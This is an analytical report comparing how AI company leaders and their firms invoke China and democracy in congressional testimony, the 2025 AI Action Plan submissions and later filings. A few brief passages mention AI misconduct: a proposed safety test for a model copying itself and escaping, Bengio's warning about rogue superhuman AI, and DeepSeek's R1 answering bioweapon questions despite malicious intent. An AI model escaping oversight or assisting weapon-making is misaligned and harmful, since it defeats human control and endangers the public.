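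Amodei thanks several people for comments on the two 2026 essays, including Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, Jason Matheny, who became head of RAND in 2022, and Brad Carson, a former congressman who campaigns for AI regulation. Essays that such people have read in draft are likely to be careful and to use Washington's terms for discussing security. Anthropic's own paper suits that audience even more closely. It praises the Trump administration's efforts to export American AI, which would help Anthropic's sales, and leaves out the limits on democratic governments that Amodei had set out four months earlier and would expand a month later. A paper about competition with China had no obvious need for them, but a reader in Congress who saw only its warning about Chinese surveillance would not have learned that Amodei also fears American surveillance.

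## What they told Congress

Executives choose the subjects of their essays, but when they testify, legislators choose most of the topics. A hearing usually begins with the witness's prepared statement, followed by questions he can guess at but not control. If he brings up China in the statement, he chose to include it, but if he mentions it only after a senator has, he may just be answering the question.

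Knowingly lying to Congress about something that matters to its work is a federal crime, and prosecutors can also charge a sworn witness with perjury. The threat of prosecution is most effective at deterring lies about facts. In May 2023 Altman told senators under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. If that had been false, the company's records could have shown it. When Senator Josh Hawley asked Amodei that July how much of Anthropic Google owned, Amodei guessed low double digits and said he would need to follow up.

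Executives can be less careful with predictions. To convict an executive of lying when he says that China will overtake America unless Congress rejects a bill, a prosecutor would have to prove that he didn't believe it. Nobody can prosecute him for saying that democracies ought to lead. Most of what executives tell Congress about China is prediction or value judgment, so the oath makes it only slightly more reliable than an essay.

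### Zuckerberg defends Facebook, April 2018

Zuckerberg testified before the Senate in April 2018, after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. He warned of "a real strategic and competitive threat" from Chinese technology companies, as Transformer recounts. He argued that if America restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors that worked under different rules.

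Zuckerberg had come prepared to reply, if anyone proposed breaking up Facebook, that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies. An Associated Press photographer captured the notes containing this reply. Sandberg made a similar argument in public the following year.

The threat he described was mainly commercial, with American companies losing to Chinese ones. Two years earlier, while Facebook was courting the Chinese government, he had jogged around Tiananmen Square for publicity. By 2018 the risks in Washington mattered more to the company than its prospects in China, and his tone had changed accordingly. He was right about the competition, though. Within a few years TikTok, owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, became one of Facebook's most serious rivals.

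### Altman asks for licenses, May 2023

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In his opening statement, he suggested that the government might require licenses and tests for models above a certain level of capability (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He also called it "essential that powerful AI is developed with democratic values in mind", and said this made American leadership critical. He was using the democracy framing in Congress more than a year before his *Washington Post* article. He did not mention China in the statement.

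Hawley had already mentioned it before any witness spoke. Later, Senator Chris Coons said the Chinese were insisting that their AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, and asked IBM's witness, rather than Altman, how America could promote AI that strengthened open societies.

Senator Lindsey Graham pressed Altman on China just after Altman had agreed that powerful AI tools should need a license and that an agency should be able to take it away. Graham told him that unless Congress did something about China, "you'll never quite get this right". Altman replied that there had to be some set of standards or controls with global effect, though he could easily have said that America must stay ahead.

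He had given Senator Dick Durbin a fuller version of this answer. He said the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programs, was a precedent, and that America could use the chip supply chain and its power over AI companies to set standards that other countries would need to join. He described chips as a way to get common rules, while Amodei, in his later essays, treats them mainly as a way to keep China behind.

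Graham also asked how AI could change warfare, which gave Altman another opportunity to talk about China. He said the subject was very far outside his expertise.

Altman named China only once, late in the hearing. Senator Peter Welch asked what dangers Congress should keep in mind if it created an AI agency. Altman said that America had to continue to lead. Welch replied that he would trust an American agency more than international discussions, and Altman said he thought America could pursue both. The first danger he named was slowing American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Welch hadn't mentioned China, so this time Altman raised it himself. But he presented it as a risk of the agency he was asking for, not as a reason to reject one. He then added a second risk, that start-ups and open-source developers might struggle with rules that OpenAI could afford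 to follow.

The senators talked about a race more readily than Altman did. Hawley asked whether he supported the six-month pause in training more powerful models that Musk and many others had called for. Altman opposed it because he thought audits and safety standards mattered more than a fixed delay. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, objected that America's adversaries were moving ahead, and Cory Booker said nobody would pause because "This thing is a race".

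Altman passed up several easy chances to emphasize the threat of China, which is fairly good evidence that he did not come to the Senate in 2023 to do that. It is weaker evidence about how much he worried about China, because a witness who wants regulation has a reason to play down the best-known argument against it.

Licensing could also have suited OpenAI, which was then ahead of its competitors. Gary Marcus, a retired psychology professor who testified beside Altman, warned of rules so burdensome that only large companies could comply. Altman's proposal partly addressed this concern. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that licenses should apply only above a threshold, preferably one based on dangerous abilities such as helping to create new biological agents. He said smaller companies and independent researchers could then work under a different framework.

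Senator John Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said that he had no equity in OpenAI and was paid enough for health insurance. His answer is evidence against direct personal profit as a motive at the time, but not against ambition or loyalty to the company. Marcus, who often criticized OpenAI, was sitting next to Altman and said he was obviously sincere about his fears. Those fears were about AI doing great harm, and China played almost no part in them.

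### Amodei speaks of adversaries, July 2023

Ten weeks later Amodei (2023) testified before the same subcommittee. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, he said more about foreign rivals than Altman had, but named none. He gave three reasons why someone who thought AI so dangerous would build it: the benefits could be profound, the best defenses against powerful AI often require powerful AI, and by giving up the technology, America would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values".

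He recommended three policies. The government should secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking machines to the trained models on companies' servers, to keep America's lead and deny the technology to "bad actors". It should require new models to pass safety tests before release. It should also fund research on testing, with its measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), overseeing the process.

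Amodei connected these policies by arguing that controlling the supply chain would give America "breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead. Zuckerberg had cited competition with China in 2018 as a reason for fewer rules, whereas Amodei was saying that a lead over foreign rivals would allow stricter ones.

He also wrote that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and "that this may be a necessary outcome". An executive who wanted only protection from foreign competitors would have had little reason to add this, because Anthropic would have had to pass the tests too. But Anthropic was behind OpenAI at the time, so rules for the most powerful models would probably have affected OpenAI first.

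The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that his spoken statement was shorter and left out the passages about handing AI to adversaries and about a necessary slowdown. He did say that America could impose strict standards without ceding its lead "to adversaries", a phrase he had not used at that point in the written version. Senators who only listened to him therefore heard about the lead, but not that he might accept slower progress.

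Blumenthal was the first to mention China at this hearing, noting with approval that it had apparently agreed that AI should not control the use of nuclear weapons. Hawley was more hostile, and asked Amodei whether America should limit or ban components made in China. Amodei said he didn't know much about that issue and worried more about where American technology ended up. A company might spend millions of dollars training a model, he said, only for a foreign state, criminals or a rogue organization to steal it.

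Hawley then asked him to imagine that China had successfully invaded Taiwan. Amodei said a very large fraction of AI chips passed through Taiwan at some stage, and called it a hot spot to be concerned about. He didn't say the word "China" in this answer or anywhere else in the hearing, which lasted more than two hours. He also urged America to build chip factories faster. He thought they might take five to seven years, and he expected some very dangerous uses of AI within two or three.

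Blumenthal later asked the panel who was closest to America in AI, and suggested China. Amodei left the answer to the two professors beside him. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who had visited China a month earlier, thought the closest competitor was probably Britain, largely because of DeepMind. He said that Americans had "slightly overstated" the threat from China, and that Chinese laboratories had mostly built inferior copies of American systems. But he thought China intended to lead, and said its companies were very good at face and voice recognition, mainly for state security.

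Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher from Montreal, said America needed to agree with China on safety measures. He also argued that no country should be alone in researching defenses against rogue superhuman AI, even if it was a democracy, because it might not remain one. Nobody at the hearing discussed this warning, which exposes a weakness in the claim that a democracy's lead makes the world safe.

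Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things Congress should do right away. Amodei chose testing and auditing, although he had put the supply chain first in his written list. His choice of a rule that would bind Anthropic suggests that he wasn't invoking foreign competition mainly to win protection from it. But the request carried little risk for him, because Congress was still far from passing such a law.

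### Altman returns, May 2025

The Senate Commerce Committee put competition in the title of Altman's next hearing, *Winning the AI Race* (2025), so nobody needed to steer him toward the subject. According to Fortune (2025), the hearing focused on beating China, and most of the lawmakers were friendly and deferential. In *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman opened with OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and told the senators that his company was not a normal one.

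Altman stressed that badly considered regulation must not slow down American AI, Fortune reported. He had made a similar point to Welch in 2023, but as a caution attached to his request for a licensing agency. This time, all four witnesses favored a hands-off approach. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described this as a notable shift for some of them, including Altman.

The shift is clearest on whether companies should need approval before they release a model. In 2023 Kennedy had asked the witnesses for specific rules in plain English. According to Hendrix, Altman gave three:

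1. A new agency would license any AI work above a certain scale, and could take the license away.
2. A model would have to pass specific safety tests before release, such as a check on whether it could copy itself and escape.
3. Independent experts would audit the results.

In 2025 Altman said that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. He was lukewarm even about a much milder idea, which Senator Maria Cantwell raised when she asked the witnesses whether they needed NIST to support the development of standards. "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," Altman replied, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025). The other three witnesses, from the chip designer AMD, the cloud company CoreWeave and Microsoft, all said yes. Cantwell was asking for one-word answers, so his reply is limited evidence of his views. But she argued that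 shared standards would help the industry move faster, as they had with electricity, so a desire to beat China didn't require him to be lukewarm about NIST's support.

Altman had also changed how he used China in his argument. In 2023 he cited it as a reason to want standards that reached beyond America, and as a danger for a licensing agency to avoid. By 2025 China was the premise of the hearing, and he cited it as a reason not to make companies wait for approval.

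He had a legitimate reason to change his mind. In 2023 Russell had found that China's AI systems were mostly copies, but DeepSeek had since come close to the best American models, so a delay of a few months might now hurt America more. But Republicans also now controlled the Senate, and President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI. OpenAI faced more competition too, so it had more to lose by waiting for approval. Any of these changes could have led him to give the same testimony.

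Amodei's record helps separate them. He faced the same Chinese competitors, and in June 2026 he was still asking for a law that would let the government block a dangerous model. Progress in China therefore did not force executives to give up on approval before release. It could still have persuaded Altman, who may judge the risks differently, but his two positions also matched what each committee wanted to hear, which was rules in the 2023 subcommittee and speed in the 2025 committee. By October 2026 he again favored strict rules for only the most powerful models, close to what he had told Ossoff.

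His claim about democracy changed much less. He tied American leadership to democratic values in 2023, and Stan reports that he has presented Congress with a choice between democratic and authoritarian AI since his 2024 article. The claim is general enough to fit either support for a licensing agency or opposition to one, so he could keep it when his policy position changed.

### Clark's testimony and the leaders Congress has heard less from

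Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified in June 2025 before the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He argued for strong export controls, as Amodei had done in his essay on DeepSeek five months earlier. The committee's whole purpose is competition with China, so Clark had to discuss it whatever his own priorities were. Amodei's essay is better evidence that the company cared about the issue, because nobody asked him to write it.

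Congress has questioned some of the five leaders about AI more than others. Senators questioned Altman and Amodei at length, but Zuckerberg's 2018 hearing was about Facebook and privacy. Hassabis and Musk have made their arguments about AI mainly in posts and interviews, where they can choose their questioners or have none. Altman's change on licensing is easy to see because two committees asked him about regulation two years apart. Hassabis or Musk could have changed their minds just as much without leaving as clear a record.

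A company that sends no witness to a hearing also can't respond there when its rivals describe it. Nobody from Meta testified at the July 2023 hearing, where Blumenthal said that the company had released its LLaMA model without much consideration of the risks. Amodei thought that the open models released so far carried fairly limited risks, but that releasing much larger ones would be very dangerous. Zuckerberg defended open models a year later, but in his open letter, where senators could not question him.

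## What the companies asked for in the 2025 AI Action Plan submissions

After revoking Biden's order on AI, President Trump told his staff to draw up an AI Action Plan, a national strategy for the technology. On February 6, 2025, his science office invited the public to suggest what should go in it, with a deadline of March 15. Every company could answer the same question, unlike in congressional hearings, where Congress picks the witnesses. NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, the official page, lists 10,068 replies. The White House (2025) released the collection on April 24.

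The government's request did much to set the tone of the replies. The government wanted ideas to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. The same month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Even a company that didn't care about China could see what kind of answer the government would welcome. Each company chose which policies to ask for and which to leave out, so the specific requests are better evidence of its motives than the tone.

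None of the five leaders signed a submission. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed that company's submission, and Anthropic and Google named no author. The documents are therefore better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what Altman or Amodei believed.

No submission from xAI has turned up among the published replies, though one could have been missed among the 10,000. Neither *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation* (Meyer, 2025), a comparison for Fortune, nor PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* lists one. Musk was then leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, so he had little need to submit a public comment to make his views known.

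### The requests side by side

Meta did not publicize its submission. Platformer, which received a copy from the company, and PYMNTS have described its main requests.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030"; the US lead is narrowing | US should stay "dominant over China"; warns of smuggling | Named only in a passage on patents | Open models are essential to beat China | Not a request |
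| **Export controls** | Keep them on China; let more countries buy US chips without caps | Stop H20 sales to China; tighten limits elsewhere; fund enforcement | "Balanced" controls that burden US cloud companies less | None on open models | OpenAI and Google through foreign sales; US developers if Chinese rivals lack chips; Meta through free release |
| **State laws** | Exempt companies that join a voluntary federal scheme | No request | Override state laws on frontier models | Warns that differing state rules raise costs | All developers |
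| **Copyright** | Protect training as fair use | No request of its own | Keep fair use and similar exceptions | Executive order declaring training fair use | All developers, at the expense of copyright holders |
| **Energy** | Faster permits, tax credits, loans, guarantees | 50 more gigawatts for AI by 2027; faster permits | Permit and grid reform | None reported | Developers, cloud and power companies |
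| **Government purchasing** | Faster security approval; funding for custom security models | Add AI wherever federal staff process text, images, audio or video | Faster approval; several vendors; no bundling | Use open models where possible | Each company as a seller |
| **Model testing** | Voluntary, through one federal office | Build federal capacity; require tests if evidence shows critical risks | Voluntary federal evaluations; one test by the home government | None reported | The public, if tests find dangers; developers, if voluntary tests replace binding ones |

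OpenAI (2025) tied all five parts of its 15-page submission to China. It argued that state laws help China by burdening American developers, and that copyright limits help China because Chinese developers will ignore them. It warned that if America builds too slowly, investors' money will flow to projects backed by the CCP. It cited China's targets for using AI in government as a reason for American agencies to buy AI faster.

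The point about state laws has some merit, because California can enforce a law against OpenAI more easily than against a Chinese lab whose model anyone can download. The link between China and federal purchasing is weaker. OpenAI wanted a faster route through FedRAMP, the government's security review for cloud software, which it said took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months under commercial standards. It suggested that the faster route could favor American companies whose own models rank in the top 20 on a recognized test. That would give OpenAI an advantage over American companies that resell other firms' models, regardless of what China did.

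On exports, OpenAI used "democratic" as a market category. The Biden-era AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers and capped how many advanced chips most of them could buy. OpenAI wanted to keep the tiers but move many more countries into the top one and remove that tier's caps. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of letting restricted technology leak to China and its allies. To reach the top tier, a country would have to commit to using AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms. OpenAI didn't say the country had to hold elections, so a monarchy that made this commitment and prevented such leaks might qualify.

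OpenAI called the whole world, except China and its few allies, the "Total Addressable Market", a term companies use for everyone they could sell to. Selling that widely follows from the view that winning means spreading American technology. It may be a sensible way to compete with Huawei, but it does little to show that the technology would strengthen democracy. OpenAI's principles included preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens, but the nearest it came to a rule was suggesting that data centers in partner countries shouldn't support military or intelligence work for human rights violators.

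### The same requests without China

Google asked for much of what OpenAI wanted, including a federal law that overrides state laws (pre-emption). But Google mentioned China only twice in its submission (2025), both times in a passage on patents. It noted that Chinese owners were acquiring American patents quickly, and wanted to keep an official procedure for challenging patents granted in error. That procedure would help Google against any patent owner, foreign or American.

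Google also wrote of a "global AI competition", and its readers in the White House knew that the main competitor was China. But it argued for pre-emption, fair use and faster permits mostly on the grounds that innovation needed them. OpenAI would probably have wanted these policies even without a Chinese rival, and China gave it a better argument for them.

Google made two requests that don't depend on which country leads in AI. It wanted government agencies to buy from several vendors and rely less on "insecure legacy vendors", and it complained about anticompetitive licensing and bundling. Here it seems to have had an American competitor in mind, since the description fits Microsoft better than any Chinese company. Google also argued that developers shouldn't be liable when customers misuse a model, because whoever controls a step in developing or using the model should be responsible for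 that step.

Meta's main policy position, support for open models, also predates DeepSeek's fame. Meta (2024) defended open models to a Commerce Department agency in March 2024, ten months before DeepSeek released R1. By 2025 it was arguing that export controls on open models would let Chinese companies set the world's standard and embed "authoritarian values" in it. Platformer points out that Meta did not mention that researchers had used its Llama model to build applications for the Chinese military. A free model helps both countries, so Meta needed to show that open release helps America more.

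Three research and advocacy groups with no models of their own to release made the same case as Meta. According to Just Security, a law and policy site that compared the submissions, they wanted America to stay at the frontier of open models because they feared that developing countries would otherwise adopt Chinese ones. Their support makes the argument more credible, but doesn't show whether it motivated Meta.

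Anthropic's (2025) requests differed more from the others. The company asked for nothing on state laws or copyright, and concentrated on chips, security against theft and the government's ability to test models. It also wrote that developers "like Anthropic" should have to test their systems if evidence shows critical risks to national security.

Other requests from Anthropic would have increased its sales or lowered its costs. It wanted the government to find every case where federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and to add AI there. It also expected training a single leading model to need about five gigawatts by 2027, and asked for 50 gigawatts for the industry. Without that power, it warned, American developers might move to authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy, where their models would be easier to steal. But developers that feared this result could refuse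 to move, so the warning is partly about what Anthropic's own industry might choose to do.

Anthropic's silence on copyright is also less significant than it seems, because a coalition it belonged to made the copyright argument on its behalf. AI Progress (2025), whose members included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, sent its own submission on March 14. It asked the government to affirm that training on publicly available works is fair use, to reject compulsory licensing and to resist "undue regulatory burdens" from Congress and the states. It mentioned that China was considering copyright laws friendlier to developers. Anthropic needn't have agreed with every line of the submission.

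### What word counts miss

Platformer found the word "safety" once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and nowhere in Meta's. OpenAI's submission actually uses it three times, once in the name of the AI Safety Institute, the government's testing body, and twice in passages about standards bodies and foreign regulators. OpenAI refers to China 36 times, using "PRC" 19 times, "CCP" 12 times, "China" three times and "Chinese" twice.

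Word counts such as 36 and three are a poor guide to the policies a company asked for. Anthropic used "China" or "Chinese" only six times in its submission, often writing "adversaries" instead, but it asked for tougher chip restrictions than OpenAI did.

Counting uses of "safety" is misleading for a similar reason. Anthropic used the word almost only in the names of institutes, but it wrote at length about models that could help someone make a biological weapon. It reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most of its questions on the subject, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Platformer compared raising safety concerns without using the word to hiding a dog's pill in peanut butter. OpenAI and Google also discussed chemical, biological and nuclear risks, under the heading of national security. The counts show that companies avoided a word the administration disliked, but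 not whether a company fears China or only finds it useful to mention.

### Two requests put to the test

OpenAI and Anthropic both used the threat from China to justify their requests, OpenAI's on copyright and Anthropic's on chips. To assess each request, it helps to ask whether the policy would work against China, whether the company would want it even without that threat, and whether the company would profit from it.

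American law allows some copying without permission as fair use, but in March 2025 courts had not settled whether this covers training AI. OpenAI argued that Chinese developers would have "unfettered access" to copyrighted data, and that if American companies lacked fair use, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Access to more data can improve a model, and Chinese developers may well face fewer legal obstacles in practice. But an American company without fair use could still buy licenses, as more than 400 Hollywood figures told the White House. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #11*, called OpenAI's position on fair use defensible but its rhetoric excessive. He favors mandatory licensing like the system for radio, which would let developers use works for a fee without negotiating with each owner. AI Progress objected that such a system would have to handle billions of works, including many whose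 owners never come forward. That is a serious practical problem, but the claim that "the race is over" would hold only if licensing were impossible or ruinously expensive, and OpenAI gave no estimate of the cost.

OpenAI would almost certainly have wanted a clear declaration of fair use even without competition from China, though its concern about China may have been real. The New York Times was already suing it over copyright, and the declaration would have saved it money on lawsuits and licenses. Platformer reports that OpenAI had lobbied for the same policy before DeepSeek became widely known.

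Anthropic's main chip request was to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 to China. Anthropic conceded that the H20 was worse than the H100 at initial training, but it was very good at generating text, which had become more important. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model produce many attempts at a problem and then trains it on the results, so a chip that generates text quickly also helps to build a better model.

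Anthropic also wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. Under the diffusion rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without a license. Anthropic asked for a lower limit, and for countries at high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with Washington before hosting more than 50,000 American chips.

These measures would affect China directly, since developers need chips to train and run models. But their effect is disputed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, told the White House that American controls hurt American companies "without meaningfully slowing China's progress". A Chinese company that can't buy an H20 may buy from Huawei instead, and so help fund a rival chip. The policy follows from Anthropic's claim only if Chinese suppliers can't soon replace the chips that the controls block.

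Without China, Anthropic would have had little reason to make its request on chip exports. Export controls would also help Anthropic commercially, since they hold back competitors and may leave more chips for American buyers. But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that trains no frontier models, also urged the government to stop chip smuggling. China therefore explains Anthropic's chip request much better than it explains OpenAI's copyright request. This doesn't show that Anthropic's leaders were more sincere, because an executive who truly feared China could still want to train on books for free.

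### What safety rules would cost the American lead

The companies argue mostly that state rules cause delay and uncertainty. OpenAI counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year, and Google warned that a "fragmented regulatory environment" would slow development. A company that must follow fifty different laws may have to build for the strictest or hire lawyers for each. The number of bills exaggerates the problem, however. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that not all of them placed requirements on private companies, and many bills never pass.

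Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, thinks the whole line of reasoning is mistaken. A law professor at Peking University, he calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice": the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He quotes OpenAI's and Google's submissions as examples. In his view, the sacrifice makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

1. Moving faster produces a lead that lasts.
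2. Regulation slows innovation substantially.
3. A country that races ahead without safeguards ends up more secure.

Abiri rejects all three. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months, so a country that loosened its rules would trade lasting protection for a few months' advantage. He also argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty. Weaker oversight, in his view, makes cyberattacks, biological weapons and uncontrollable AI more likely, so each country's attempt to get ahead would leave all of them more exposed.

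The shrinking gap can also support the opposite conclusion. OpenAI cited the same trend to argue that America can't afford any delay, and a narrow lead is easier to lose. The underlying disagreement is about how much a few months' lead matters, which depends largely on recursive self-improvement. His second point is weaker because much of the research he relies on is about environmental rules, and an emissions limit on cars may not resemble a safety test for a language model.

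He also says the race framing helps drive deregulation, which the submissions only partly support. Trump had revoked Biden's order before the companies wrote their submissions, so they can't have caused that decision, although earlier lobbying may have contributed. Anthropic used the same framing to ask for more government testing and stricter controls, so the framing can also support regulation when the speaker thinks the rules protect the lead.

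The blogger Scott Alexander tried to quantify the second assumption in his Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require the largest developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report what they find. He estimated that two nonprofits that do similar tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million, so he allowed $25 million for a large company. He expected the next leading model to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would cost at most about a thousandth of that.

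People at AI laboratories told him that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1 percent. He added another 1 percent for the stricter rules that campaigners might seek next. He put America's advantage in computing power at ten to one. If rules raise the cost of training by 2 percent, the same budget buys 2 percent less, and a model that would have been ten times larger than China's best is about 9.8 times larger.

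Alexander sympathizes with the safety movement, and his inputs are rough, but they would have to be very wrong to change the result. If safety rules added 10 percent to costs instead of 2, the advantage would still be about nine to one. He cites an estimate that allowing exports of a newer Nvidia chip would reduce the advantage to about two to one. He therefore finds it odd that some people who warn that safety rules will help China also want to sell China chips.

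The same arithmetic applies to copyright. If licenses added $2.5 billion to the cost of a $25 billion training run, the ten-to-one advantage would again fall only to about nine to one. For OpenAI's warning to be right, licensing would have to cost far more or leave out irreplaceable works.

The estimate is weaker for rules that cause delays. Alexander equates the ten-to-one advantage with a lead of one to two years. If a government took three months to approve each model, and nobody could use it until then, the wait would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, or half of a six-month lead. The companies therefore have a better argument against slow approval than against disclosure and testing.

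Alexander also concedes that some rules could do more damage, such as a Colorado law requiring organizations that use AI for important decisions to assess it for discrimination every year. He thinks such duties could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from adopting AI, and he expects China to compete hardest on adoption. Yet OpenAI specifically asked for relief from state laws on "frontier model security", citing California's SB 1047 as an example. That bill, which the governor had vetoed in 2024, was stricter than the laws Alexander estimated would cost little, but it was still closer to those laws than to the kind he thinks could make America lose the race.

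### The July 2025 plan

The AI Action Plan is dated July 23, 2025, and has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (House Science Committee, 2026). It contains more than 90 policy actions, according to *White House Releases America's AI Action Plan*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

All the companies got something from the plan. It called for faster permits for data centers and power, and for more AI in federal agencies. It also encouraged open models, as Meta had asked. Fox Business' *America 'going to win' AI race against China, Trump declares* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called the announcement "incredibly important". The administration proposed withholding federal money from states with burdensome AI rules. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote that full pre-emption would need an act of Congress, but the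 White House could try withholding funds without one. The plan did not address copyright.

Anthropic did worst on export controls. In May the government announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule and not enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq. That suited Google, which had complained that the rule burdened cloud companies, but Anthropic had wanted the rule tightened. The administration also restricted exports of the H20 chip in the spring, but reversed this shortly before the plan came out.

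Anthropic welcomed most of the plan and wrote that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its own. Its examples were faster permits, federal purchasing and continued work by the government's testing center. These matches don't prove that Anthropic influenced the plan, because OpenAI and Google had asked for some of the same things.

Anthropic then objected to the H20 decision. It argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth, which is how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory, and that Huawei couldn't make enough chips. Selling the H20, it said, would therefore relieve a shortage just as the contest was entering a new phase. The company appealed to the administration's own goal in opposing the sales, warning that they would "squander an opportunity to extend American AI dominance".

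Anthropic also wanted the plan to require developers to publish their safety tests, and it opposed stopping states from passing AI laws while Congress did nothing. Both positions would leave Anthropic with more obligations, so they are better evidence of concern about the risks than its stand on the H20, which would have helped its business if the government had adopted it. Anthropic had said nothing about state laws in March, when its submission might have influenced the plan.

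### Later filings

OpenAI (2025) wrote to the same White House office again on October 27. It praised the plan for recognizing that America's lead depended on "chips, data, talent and energy", and it welcomed the Energy Department's efforts to build power infrastructure faster. Energy had been one of five subjects in March and was now the main one.

OpenAI's position on Chinese models changed more sharply. In March 2025 it had suggested that data centers in top-tier countries might have to ban Chinese equipment and Chinese models that create privacy and security risks. In July 2026 it signed the open letter against restricting open-weight models, which came soon after reports that the administration was considering a ban on Chinese ones. The letter began with 25 signatories, according to Benzinga's *Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Nvidia and 21 Others Sign Letter* (2026). Foundation Capital's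 *The U.S. should build open models, not ban them* reports that the number later passed 200 and that the letter doesn't name China.

The emphasis had clearly moved, although a company could consistently support a ban in sensitive data centers and oppose one for everybody else. In the text published by Microsoft (2026), the signatories argue that America's leadership will depend less on any one frontier model than on an open ecosystem that "diffuses into every sector". In 2025, OpenAI had made a similar argument about spreading American AI, but had combined it with a warning about the dangers of building on DeepSeek.

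Meta's later choices test its claim that open models are essential to beating China. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Meta planned to keep some of its largest new models proprietary. If openness were essential to beating China, the most capable models would seem the most important to release. Meta may have judged them too valuable to give away, or too dangerous, since it had told the government in 2024 that it sometimes withheld tools for that reason. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Meta still released new open-weight models in August, and that Zuckerberg criticized American "restrictions" that he thought benefited "foreign labs".

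## What systematic studies of these texts have found

Several researchers have sorted the Action Plan submissions, Senate testimony, executives' essays or press coverage into categories, or compared them closely for recurring themes. None set out to measure how often the five leaders invoke China or democracy, so their results only partly answer that question.

### Whether the companies speak with one voice

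In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School study, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) asked what the 10,068 replies to the White House had in common and whether the technology industry was united. They read 45 replies closely, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and used a language model to classify the full set. The model gave most replies two of six labels: accelerationist, responsible AI advocate, open AI innovator, safety advocate, public interest AI and national security hawk.

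The studies found that nearly all the companies wanted America to lead but disagreed about how. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon were accelerationists, who wanted speed and few rules. IBM, Microsoft and Intel put more weight on trust and documentation. Anthropic was the industry's main safety advocate and also one of the hawks. Google was grouped with IBM, Microsoft and Intel for its views on transparency, and with the accelerationists for wanting to override state laws.

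OpenAI tied every part of its submission to China, yet it is missing from the study's summary list of hawks, which names Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft. The study's coding rules help explain why. They list "compete with China" as a typical accelerationist phrase, but also require the model to choose "hawk" when a comment stresses American leadership in international competition. OpenAI's submission fits both descriptions. We therefore can't use the hawk label to determine which companies invoked China most.

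To check the sorting, Carvão and colleagues compared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The models agreed on the type of organization about 99% of the time and on its worldview about 85% of the time. That is fairly good for six overlapping categories, but two models can make the same mistake, and Carvão and colleagues report no comparison with comments labeled by people. They then chose Gemini because it was cheaper and rewrote the instructions to reduce errors, so the 85% applies to an earlier version of the test, not to the final labels.

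The totals are weak evidence about AI companies in any case. The paper discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or vague, and classed 16 of the rest as coming from large technology companies, 249 from smaller ones and investors, and 9,318 from "civil society". That last group included private individuals and every trade association, whatever its industry. Under this rule, AI Progress, the coalition that spoke for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on copyright, counts as civil society. The paper also calls the replies a representative snapshot of American opinion, but people chose whether to write in, and many did so because they were angry about AI's use of creative work. For this report, the close reading of 45 submissions is more useful than the count of 10,000.

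*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025), a study of executives' own writing, also found wide disagreement. It looked for excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. The study began with 19 powerful executives and investors, found 32 texts of at least 750 words published since 2017, and kept two each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. The seven include Altman and Amodei but not Zuckerberg. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that met the criteria.

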